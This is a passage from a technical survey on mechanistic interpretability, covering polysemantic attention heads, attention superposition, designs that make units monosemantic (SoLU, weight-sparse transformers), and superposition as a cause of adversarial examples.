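Head 1.4 of a small four-layer, attention-only transformer was one of the first heads to have several roles tested causally. In 5,000 texts from the model's training data, which mixed web text and code, it most often attended to the few tokens just before the current one. Elsewhere it acted as an induction head, or attended from an indented line of code to an earlier line with deeper indentation.

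To test whether these behaviours mattered, researchers wrote code-like prompts for each one. At the relevant token, they forced the head to attend only to the start of the text, then checked how often the model still ranked the correct next token first.

| Behaviour | Normal | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to the preceding tokens | 100% | 80% |

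In the last case, the model usually still ranked the correct token first, but that token's average probability fell from 0.87 to 0.40. The same intervention at other tokens had little effect. The head therefore has a causal role in all three behaviours. However, the prompts came from a few templates and do not show how much each behaviour contributes in ordinary text.

#### Successors and acronyms

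Estimates of these contributions exist for a head in a larger model. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second", and found them in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. The strongest one in Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0, also had other uses.

Gould and colleagues ran the model on 128 passages of 512 tokens from its training data. At each token, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average and measured how much worse the prediction became. Predicting successors accounted for 38.2 percent of the head's total benefit. About a third came from three other behaviours: copying earlier tokens, predicting an item beyond the next one in a series, and completing acronyms, such as "AP" after "access points (". The remaining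 28.7 percent did not fit any of the four categories.

Some of these behaviours are more distinct from succession than others. Predicting "third" after "first" may be a side effect of the succession role, since the head's weights generally favour later items in a series over earlier ones. The head's behaviour on acronyms is much harder to explain as a form of succession.

Gould and colleagues found it surprising that one head handles both succession and acronyms, because the two behaviours can be relevant at the same token. After "the First Limited Corporation," the next token could be "Second" or "FLC". In the toy models of superposition, features that share a dimension tend not to occur together. The combination is less surprising in a head because, although the two roles compete for attention, the OV circuit can map number words to their successors and capitalised words to acronyms without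 sharing an output direction.

#### The line width head

Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, whose roles are easier to separate. Earlier work had studied how this head measures the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, the head has two other roles. The model's tokenizer splits the years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

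To check whether these cases are distinct within the head itself, Luger and colleagues collected the token pairs that gave its largest outputs. They plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the few directions in which each varied most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. Such plots can be misleading, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect attention. But the three behaviours also accounted for most of the examples they examined in ordinary text.

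This head's roles should rarely compete, since a token cannot be both a line break and the last digits of a year. When the team tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986. This limit is unexplained, and there was no sign of it in the earlier examples.

Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the head is also in superposition with other heads. To test its polysemanticity more directly, they propose finding weights for three separate heads, each with one of the behaviours, and checking whether their combined output matches the original head's.

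### Head 10.7 and copy suppression

The best-documented case of a head with one main role is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) found that it mostly stops the model from wrongly repeating words. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and writes a vector that makes "love" less likely, which leaves more probability for "war".

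Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found heads that seemed to work against the right answer. Some lowered the score of the correct name in Mary-and-John sentences, while others lowered the score of the token that an induction head would predict in a repeated sequence. McDougall and colleagues explain both as copy suppression. A researcher who tested a head on only these two tasks could record two roles for it, even though one description covers both.

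They tested this description on the head's weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7 percent of tokens, the token was among the ten that the output suppressed most. They then gave the head a query representing the prediction of one token and compared that query with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7 percent of tokens, the best-matching key was the predicted token's own.

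#### How much the description explains

The next test was to remove everything else the head does. McDougall and colleagues kept its output only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next. From each of these outputs, they kept only the part that lowers the score of the token it came from. They measured the result as

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{kept}})}{D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{removed}})}$$

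Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over a large sample of web text. $\pi$ is the model's normal predictions, $\pi_{\text{kept}}$ is its predictions with the reduced head, and $\pi_{\text{removed}}$ is its predictions when the head's whole direct contribution is replaced with its average. If the reduced head left the predictions unchanged, the value would be 100 percent.

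With both the output and the source tokens restricted, the reduced version of the head preserved 76.9 percent of the effect. Restricting only the output preserved 81.1 percent, and restricting only the source tokens preserved 95.2 percent. In the 1 percent of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, the reduced version preserved more of the effect, 88.1 percent.

The restriction on source tokens is fairly loose. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it keeps 50, including many that the model is unlikely to predict. A stricter version, which limited the head's queries to predicted tokens, preserved less of the effect. McDougall and colleagues also do not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly. The remaining 23.1 percent could include a second role or reflect an imprecise description of the first.

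#### What the survey made of it

Krzyzanowski's survey of all 144 heads seems to have missed this role. Its published summary doesn't list 10.7 among the notable heads in layer 10, and it marks only 10.10 there as possibly monosemantic. Kissane and colleagues found some SAE features for copy suppression in GPT-2 small, but their late-layer SAEs may have lacked features for 10.7.

Feature splitting could also have hidden the role. McDougall and colleagues' examples include suppressing "Adobe", "Beijing" and "cocaine". If an SAE had a separate feature for each word, a reader could easily think the head dealt with unrelated subjects. If head 10.7 is one of the 130 that the survey did not class as monosemantic, it is another reason to doubt that 90 percent is a true lower bound.

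### Heads that are hard to classify

Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 may have a single role that is too broad to describe precisely. Earlier work identified it as an answer selection head, which attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question and copies its label. Luger and colleagues found that none of its strongest activations in ordinary text were in multiple-choice questions. They then traced which features determined its attention in several kinds of text, including code that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers.

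Each time, the OV circuit copied content stored at the token the head attended to. The QK circuit matched features for "this is the relevant content" with features for "about to produce that content". The features it matched differed, however, and those for multiple-choice questions never appeared together with those for sentiment.

To find out whether these were separate roles, the team examined how the head's key weights transformed the "correct answer" feature. Other features for relevant content were nearly at right angles to it in the residual stream but close to it after this transformation. When the team ran the same test on a years feature in the line width head, all the closest features concerned years. The answer selection head therefore seems to treat many kinds of relevant content alike.

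Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they examined only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test on others. The description "copies the relevant content" can't predict where the head will attend unless one can determine independently what the model has marked as relevant.

A broad role can still have a precise description. Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. It matches the "ee" sound at the ends of the two lines and makes another line break more likely. This is a form of induction in which the OV circuit works as usual, and the only difference is that the QK circuit matches a sound instead of a repeated token.

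#### A head that responds to the odd one out

Researchers have identified one precise mechanism in a third head of the same model, but they have not found a description that covers everything the head does. It attends mostly between the names of places, people and teams. The pattern was unclear at first, so Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say they are all in one country, although one is foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city.

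They found the same pattern in the weights. After they subtracted the average over all countries or cities, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17. The head's weights reverse the sign, so a country's own cities receive less attention. The team calls this same-set suppression.

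The head's behaviour in ordinary text was less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

This fits same-set suppression, but the median weight was only 0.27 for the other 51 African countries the team tried. Naming a country other than Zambia therefore explains only part of the attention. Some of the head's other examples were not about places, or had no odd one out. The team believes it has isolated part of what the head does with places, but it could not separate this cleanly from the rest.

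### When several heads share a task

The attention superposition hypothesis proposes that a single attention behaviour can be spread over several heads, each of which also takes part in other behaviours. Evidence that several heads contribute to one task is not enough to establish this, because each head could still have a role that makes sense by itself.

In the simplest case, one head duplicates another. Like head 10.7, head 11.10 in GPT-2 small suppresses copying, and it often compensates when 10.7 is ablated, according to the preprint *Copy Suppression* (2023). The two heads are redundant, but researchers could understand either one without studying the other.

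Heads can also make different contributions to the same answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B completes "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found "subject heads", which promote facts about the Colosseum such as "Italy" and "Rome", and "relation heads", which promote many different countries. Both kinds promote "Italy", so their sum favours it more reliably than either would alone. Subject heads can promote facts even when they are irrelevant, as when one promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

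Other heads, called "mixed heads," do both jobs at once. They attend partly to the subject and partly to the words that state the relation, and add a separate contribution from each. Chughtai and colleagues classified a head as mixed if neither source contributed more than ten times as much as the other. As in the earlier example with dates and addresses, the head divides its attention at a single token. But here both contributions support the right answer, so it is debatable whether the head has two roles or one.

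### Toy models of attention superposition

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan described the first toy model of attention superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). They trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain "skip-trigrams" were unusually common. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". For example:

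$$0 \ldots 1 \to 4, \qquad 0 \ldots 2 \to 5$$

A single head cannot implement both rules by attending to the 0. Its output depends on the token it attends to, so it would write the same vector whether the current token was 1 or 2. When there were more conflicting rules than heads, the trained models spread the rules over several heads. In the researchers' example, every rule involved at least two heads.

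Two months later, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out how a model with only two heads could solve the task. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), they wrote that they no longer felt certain it was an example of attention superposition. In their solution, the first head always attends to the current token and predicts whatever would follow if a 0 had appeared earlier. The second attends to the 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's prediction. If the current token is 1, the contributions to the score of 4 are:

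| Earlier text | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains a 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| contains no 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The same two heads can handle many such rules without error, so the original models were not necessarily short of heads. Each head has a simple description, and the second uses softmax competition to implement an "if present, otherwise" rule. However, models trained on the task divided the rules between the heads instead of assigning each head one of the two jobs.

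*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposes another reason why heads share behaviours. In its task, the current token stays the same, but what a head should copy from one earlier token depends on other earlier tokens that it is not attending to. A single head's attention pattern cannot easily express this dependence, so several heads have to interact.

A second model from Anthropic, in 2024, more closely resembles the toy models of neurons. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly generated the output of five artificial heads and trained a model with only two heads to reproduce it. They gave the smaller model the five attention patterns, and it learned to combine them into two, using the same combination for the OV weights. The five behaviours formed a regular arrangement in the two available dimensions, much like features in superposition. This generally happened only when the OV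 weights were sparse.

The result shows that attention behaviours can share heads in this way, but the model was given its attention patterns and did not have to compute them from queries and keys. The result therefore gives little information about what happens when behaviours that share a head compete in the softmax.

### Evidence from trained models

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for attention superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained a sparse substitute for an attention layer, made up of 100,000 features. Each feature detects something at one token and moves it to later tokens, using its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. In a second version, each feature could use only one head's pattern.

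With this restriction, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The features also looked worse, and more of them connected tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for superposition. However, a feature that can combine several patterns is more flexible than one limited to a single pattern, whether or not the original model uses superposition, and this could explain some of the unrestricted substitute's advantage.

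They found a similar advantage across layers. An SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs at the same error. The team had chosen these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so part of the reduction could come from the two layers doing the same thing, as heads 10.7 and 11.10 do.

#### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

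He and colleagues measured the sharing differently, using the simpler units that they had trained to replace the heads of Pythia-160M. In their method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), groups of 64 units share query and key weights, and only the 64 most active units contribute at each token.

After training, He and colleagues estimated how much of each unit's output came from each of the original heads. They then counted how many heads it took to account for more than 90 percent of that output.

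| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| one | about one half |
| two | about one quarter |
| three | about one eighth |
| more than three | about one eighth |

By this count, about half of the units draw on more than one head. Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues say about 25 percent of units are spread over several heads, which would match this count if they meant only units that need three or more. The count also depends on the threshold, since a unit that gets 88 percent of its output from one head counts as spread over several, but at 91 percent it would count as belonging to one.

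A Lorsa unit spread across several heads is not necessarily evidence of superposition. In one example, a unit performs induction for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7, each of which is an induction head on its own. Because a Lorsa unit corresponds to one output direction, it can combine the contributions of two heads that do the same thing.

The units are also products of a training method. He et al. found that performance fell sharply when they used fewer than 64 dimensions for the queries and keys, so deciding where to attend may be hard to break into simpler parts. Reconstruction was slightly worse when they fixed the query and key weights to those of the original heads than when the units learned their own. A unit can therefore match the output of several heads without matching any of their attention patterns.

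Even Lorsa units sometimes have to work together. Given "36+62=", Llama-3.1-8B uses three of them to move the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. 36 is the only number that activates all three. As with the subject and relation heads, each unit can be described separately, but none identifies the number alone.

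#### Why nobody has a confirmed example

In 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected attention superposition but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are considered together. This is more specific than what the earlier results showed, so their statement does not contradict those results. The "you" unit does not qualify, because each of its two heads is recognisable as an induction head. The heads that together help Claude Haiku 3.5 place line breaks do not qualify either, because each is interpretable alone.

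The other studies measured how well attention layers can be rebuilt from simpler parts, and how many heads contribute to each part. Their results suggest that heads often share behaviours, but do not distinguish superposition from duplication or from effects of the method. Jermyn and colleagues' comparison comes closest to doing so, since limiting features to single heads made them less interpretable and less accurate. However, they did not isolate a particular behaviour visible only in several heads at once.

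A behaviour spread across several heads could be difficult to find by inspecting heads one at a time. Luger and colleagues suggest looking for one that appears only in the weak activations of many heads, where each head seems to have a clear and different role when strongly active. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Hebrew text that was similarly hidden among neurons. To confirm such a case in attention heads, researchers would have to identify the heads involved and show that their combined attention between tokens follows a pattern that none of them has alone.

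## What monosemantic units cost and what they gain

Making units monosemantic has had almost no downside in some toy networks. In small language models, however, one of the most interpretable designs needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model, and some of its units are still polysemantic. To make units monosemantic, researchers have tried changing the activation function, the starting point of training, the number of active neurons and the number of connections. Alternatively, they can leave the network unchanged and decompose its activations after training, which doesn't affect performance but introduces errors into the explanation.

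### Making neurons compete

In a standard MLP layer, each neuron applies its nonlinearity without regard to the other neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function called SoLU, which makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \operatorname{softmax}(x)_i$$

Consider a layer of eight neurons and two input vectors of equal length, one concentrated on a single neuron and the other spread over four:

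$$(4,0,0,0,0,0,0,0) \to (3.5,0,0,0,0,0,0,0)$$
$$(2,2,2,2,0,0,0,0) \to (0.44,0.44,0.44,0.44,0,0,0,0)$$

The concentrated vector keeps most of its length, while the spread-out one shrinks from 4 to 0.9. This difference favors aligning features with single neurons.

With SoLU alone, models generally performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then followed the SoLU with a LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. With this addition, models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters, performed as well as ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

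To measure interpretability, some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model they came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the interpretable share rose from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33 to 42 percent, which could be due to chance with 60 neurons in each group. The neurons of larger models may also represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

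SoLU also let Elhage and colleagues easily interpret many neurons in early MLP layers, which they had made almost no progress in understanding before. One of these neurons responded to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans.

The LayerNorm may have let superposition return. In the example above, it would rescale both outputs to the same length, so the spread-out vector would no longer be weaker. Elhage and colleagues suspect that features not aligned with neurons pass through the SoLU as small activations, which the LayerNorm then amplifies. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated inputs were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. This check was informal, covered only one neuron, and was not blinded.

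The researchers also saw the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since models did worse when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and improved when the LayerNorm could restore them. But a LayerNorm can also make training easier by keeping activations at a suitable scale, which is why they originally added it.

In a later note, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about their readability measure. A neuron's strongest activations reveal little about its weaker ones, especially in an architecture that encourages clean strong activations, so the 60 percent figure is not an estimate of the share of monosemantic neurons.

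### Equal loss with different neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that a network can sometimes have monosemantic neurons without increasing its loss. Their toy data had 512 features, each active one time in 64, so about eight were active at once. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer had to recover the features from those numbers.

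They measured how monosemantic neuron $i$ was by activating one feature at a time:

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j h_i(F_j)}$$

Here $h_i(F_j)$ is the neuron's activation when only feature $j$ is present. The sum leaves out negative activations. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to four scores 0.25. Jermyn and colleagues counted neurons scoring above 0.999 as monosemantic.

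Networks with 1,024 hidden neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates, but their neurons differed greatly. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Training had settled in different minima, and the polysemantic ones did not have lower loss. This resembles the accidental account of polysemanticity, in which neurons share features without any benefit to the network.

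The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative constants $b$, which probably help them ignore weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started new networks with constants of about −1. No neuron is active at that level, so training has no signal. To start it, they gradually shrank the constants towards zero until neurons began to respond, and they stopped shrinking them for the second half of training. These networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested.

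They still had a small group of polysemantic neurons. There were 33 with 32 input dimensions, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. Together, these neurons mainly computed a linear correction to the output.

#### When monosemantic neurons are free

With more than 512 neurons, enough for one per feature, the networks that started with negative constants had slightly lower loss than those that started near zero. With 256 to 512 neurons, their loss was slightly higher. With 128 or fewer, there was no visible difference.

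The features also have to be rare. Monosemantic neurons became less common once about 16 features were active at the same time, and almost none remained at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions. The task matters too. When the network had to compute absolute values, more monosemantic networks had lower loss, but negative starting constants reliably produced them only when the researchers also shrank the constants more slowly.

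Even when the loss is equal, the extra width requires more compute. One neuron per feature meant at least eight neurons per input dimension in this task, whereas GPT-2 small has four. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the compute that wide layers need by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that ordinary layers achieved a lower loss with the same compute.

### Why sparse activations are not enough

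Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition, a possible cause of polysemantic neurons, by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once. Some models allowed only one active neuron at a time, which rules out superposition, but their neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each input has one of four equally common features, A to D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. The cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for language models, is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The table compares two possible neurons by this loss and by the squared error of the same predictions.

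| Neuron is on for | Probability of the correct token | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for A, ⅓ for B, C and D | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | ½ for every feature | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under cross-entropy, the polysemantic neuron is better because vague information about every input lowers the loss more than exact information about a quarter of them. This neuron is not in superposition, because its output does not distinguish A from B. Under squared error the two neurons are equally good, so equal loss in toy models trained on squared error is weak evidence about language models.

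In this example, the cross-entropy loss has a simple form:

$$L = H(\text{feature}) - H(\text{neuron})$$

$H$ is the entropy, or average uncertainty, of the feature or of the neuron's on/off state. The first term is fixed, so the loss is lowest when the neuron's state is most uncertain, which means it is on as close to half the time as possible. With 1,000 equally common features, the best neuron would respond to 500 of them. But a common feature can still get its own neuron. If A made up 70 percent of inputs and the others 10 percent each, a neuron for A alone would have a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.44 for a neuron that also responded to B.

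Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture cannot make language models fully monosemantic. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that sparse activations do not make up for a shortage of neurons. It has too few neurons to tell the four features apart. With a separate neuron for each feature, the monosemantic solution would have a loss of zero, so the example doesn't rule out that a wide enough network could be monosemantic.

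### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections between units. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share they kept fell gradually during training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point.

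With so few nonzero weights, a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections. The residual stream's coordinates also stop being arbitrary, because rotating them would turn most of the zero weights into nonzero ones.

#### Circuit sizes

Gao and colleagues tested their models on 20 simple choices between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, measured by number of connections, that still performed well with everything outside it fixed at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on the training data. Removing a circuit from the full sparse model severely damaged its performance on the corresponding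 task.

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

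The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in closing these strings. On the full training data, some of the circuit's nodes were exactly monosemantic but others were not.

To keep track of nested lists, the sparse model uses a second circuit that averages a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

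The 16-fold difference may overstate the advantage of sparse weights, because the researchers counted individual residual stream coordinates as nodes. Arora and colleagues found with Llama that a similar choice had made dense models look much worse in earlier comparisons.

#### Loss, compute and scale

Gao and colleagues found that, in a model with a fixed number of weights, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. A wider model has more possible places for each connection and fewer connections per neuron on average. The trade-off between readability and performance therefore becomes less severe as models grow, but they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

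The main drawback of the sparse models is that they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as dense models of comparable ability. Better software could reduce this, but current chips are built for dense matrices. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in its matrix multiplication units and only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip, and irregularly placed weights are hard to process in the faster units. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

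Some polysemanticity also remains, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where several nodes share a concept and take part in other tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be advantageous. Another possibility is that their models are too narrow, since they have thousands of units per layer, while a large SAE has millions of entries.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied the same idea to single weights. It examined one of Gao and colleagues' coding models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M, another dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted individually, unlike in the dense models. A weight in a dense network can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

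### Mixtures of experts

Mixture-of-experts models can add neurons with less compute. Gao and colleagues suggest that these models could also have more nonzero weights without forcing them to share tasks, and propose combining mixture-of-experts with sparse weights. The phrase neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski found in Gemma 4's routed experts are consistent with this idea.

Other designs go further and make each expert a single linear neuron that a router can switch on or off. Replacing the ordinary MLP layers of language models with these neurons has improved predictions at equal compute. In a small case study, the neurons formed groups with related meanings and helped the model recall facts. These results suggest that a more readable architecture need not perform worse, but they do not show that each neuron has only one meaning, since neurons grouped by related meanings could also have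 others.

### Interference and adversarial examples

Sharing can also harm the model itself. Interference is usually small on ordinary inputs, but someone can choose an input that makes many small interferences add up. This could help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but in a way that causes a network to make a mistake.

Suppose an attacker changes the strengths of many features by amounts $\delta_i$, with a total length of $\epsilon$. The largest shift they can cause in the reading of another feature $j$, without changing that feature itself, is

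$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert=\epsilon}\ \sum_{i\neq j}\delta_i\,(d_i\cdot d_j) = \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2}$$

In the earlier example of 30,720 features sharing 3,072 neurons, each feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to 9. The attacker could therefore shift a reading by $3\epsilon$, three times the effect of applying the whole change to the feature itself. A random change of the same length would typically shift it by about $0.02\epsilon$.

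#### Toy models and image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes models vulnerable to small input changes that cause large errors. They used toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied how often features were active. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. This may be because a feature in an opposite pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker cannot add up many small overlaps.

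They also tested the reverse direction by including attacked inputs in training. The resulting models were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that this training makes a network stop representing features that are easy to attack, so fewer features share the space. The dropped features had more interference on average than the remaining ones, which tended to form opposite pairs.

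In a real image classifier, ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They also couldn't measure it, so they used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a substitute. At the same sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust models more accurately. This is consistent with less superposition, but robust training might also make activations easier to reconstruct for other reasons, such as removing fine detail.

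They also counted the SAE features that were active during an attack. In the last stage of ResNet18, a strong attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, while a weaker one raised it only to 128.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more specific prediction about the direction of attacks. Their toy networks compressed evidence for several classes into a few dimensions and then chose the class with the most evidence. If $W_e$ is the compressing matrix and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions from which the network reads the original class and the attacker's target class, the most efficient change to the input is

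$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this formula, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it represented each class in a direction perpendicular to the others, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

The geometry also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data led to nearly identical arrangements, and 98 percent transferred.

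Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, and narrowed the layer before the final classification. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of the eight classes other than its source and target.

| Dimensions before classification | Accuracy on ordinary images | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
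|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

As expected, the correlation falls as the classes get more dimensions. With two dimensions, some of it is probably unavoidable, because all ten class scores depend on the same two numbers. With ten dimensions, attacks still succeeded, but the overlaps between classes explained little about them. Those attacks may exploit superposition in earlier layers or something unrelated to it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary.

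These results concern overlapping feature directions rather than polysemantic neurons themselves, so aligning already perpendicular features with the neurons would not make a network harder to attack. If overlap is a major cause of adversarial examples, making a network more robust requires storing fewer features or using a larger network. Gorton and Lewis regard this trade-off as unavoidable.

### Changing the network or decomposing it afterwards

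For people who want to understand or edit a network, the main drawback of polysemantic units is that they cannot treat each unit separately. Removing a neuron to erase one behaviour may damage another. Finding more specialised neurons does not always help much, since restricting knowledge edits to neurons that distinguish word senses made the edits only slightly more selective.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argued in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that MLP layers make detailed circuit analysis difficult because an interpretable feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To address this, they trained transcoders on the finished model. Arora and colleagues have since found circuits of about 200 neurons in an unmodified dense model, which suggests that the difficulty was smaller than it seemed for at least some behaviours.

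Decomposing a finished model has two advantages over building an interpretable one. The model keeps its performance, and the dictionary can be very wide without slowing the model in ordinary use. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. They also point out that cross-entropy training tends to favor polysemantic units, but that this does not apply to their SAEs, which learn from squared error.

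The disadvantage is that the decomposition is only approximate. If $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of an activation vector $x$, then

$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

where $e$ is the error. Running the model on $\hat{x}$ alone changes its behaviour. Adding $e$ back restores the behaviour, but part of the explanation is then a vector that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues consider this an important reason to work with neurons directly, since neurons have no reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues add that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the method of decomposition and not just the model.

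Shabalin and Piotrowski found evidence in Gemma 3 4B that a transcoder can predict an MLP layer's output without responding to changes in the input as the layer does. They compared how small changes to the layer's input affected the outputs of the layer and its transcoder. Most of the agreement came from transcoder features that copied single neurons. The other features agreed less well with the layer, and their weights had moved less from their random starting values.

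Gao and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by training a sparse model alongside a dense one. At each layer, small networks called bridges translate the activations of one model into those of the other. They trained the bridges to let a computation start in one model and finish in the other while still matching the dense model's predictions.

They tested the bridges by changing a single sparse-model coordinate that represents the type of quotation mark, then translating the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a similar test on Python lines containing `return True`, which should end with a new line, they changed a coordinate to resemble its value for `while True`, which should be followed by a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

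These tests used models with only four layers, and the bridges have their own reconstruction errors. Using this method to explain everything a frontier model does would take too much compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusing requests.
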